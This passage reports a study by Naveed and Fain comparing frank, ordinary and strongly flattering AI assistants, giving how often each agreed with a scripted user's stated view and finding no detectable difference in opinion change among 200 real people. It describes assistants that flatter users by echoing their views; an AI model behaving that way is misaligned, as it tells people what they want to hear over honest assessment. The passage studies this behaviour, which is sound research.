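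Naveed and Fain used both scripted tests and real people, and the results differed. On one set of questions, the frank assistant agreed with the scripted user's stated view 55 percent of the time, the ordinary one 72 percent and the strongly flattering one 90 percent. When real people discussed public policy with the same assistants, the study found no detectable difference in how often they changed their opinions. With only 200 people divided among four assistants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, a large difference between assistants in a scripted test doesn't guarantee a large difference in what people come to believe.
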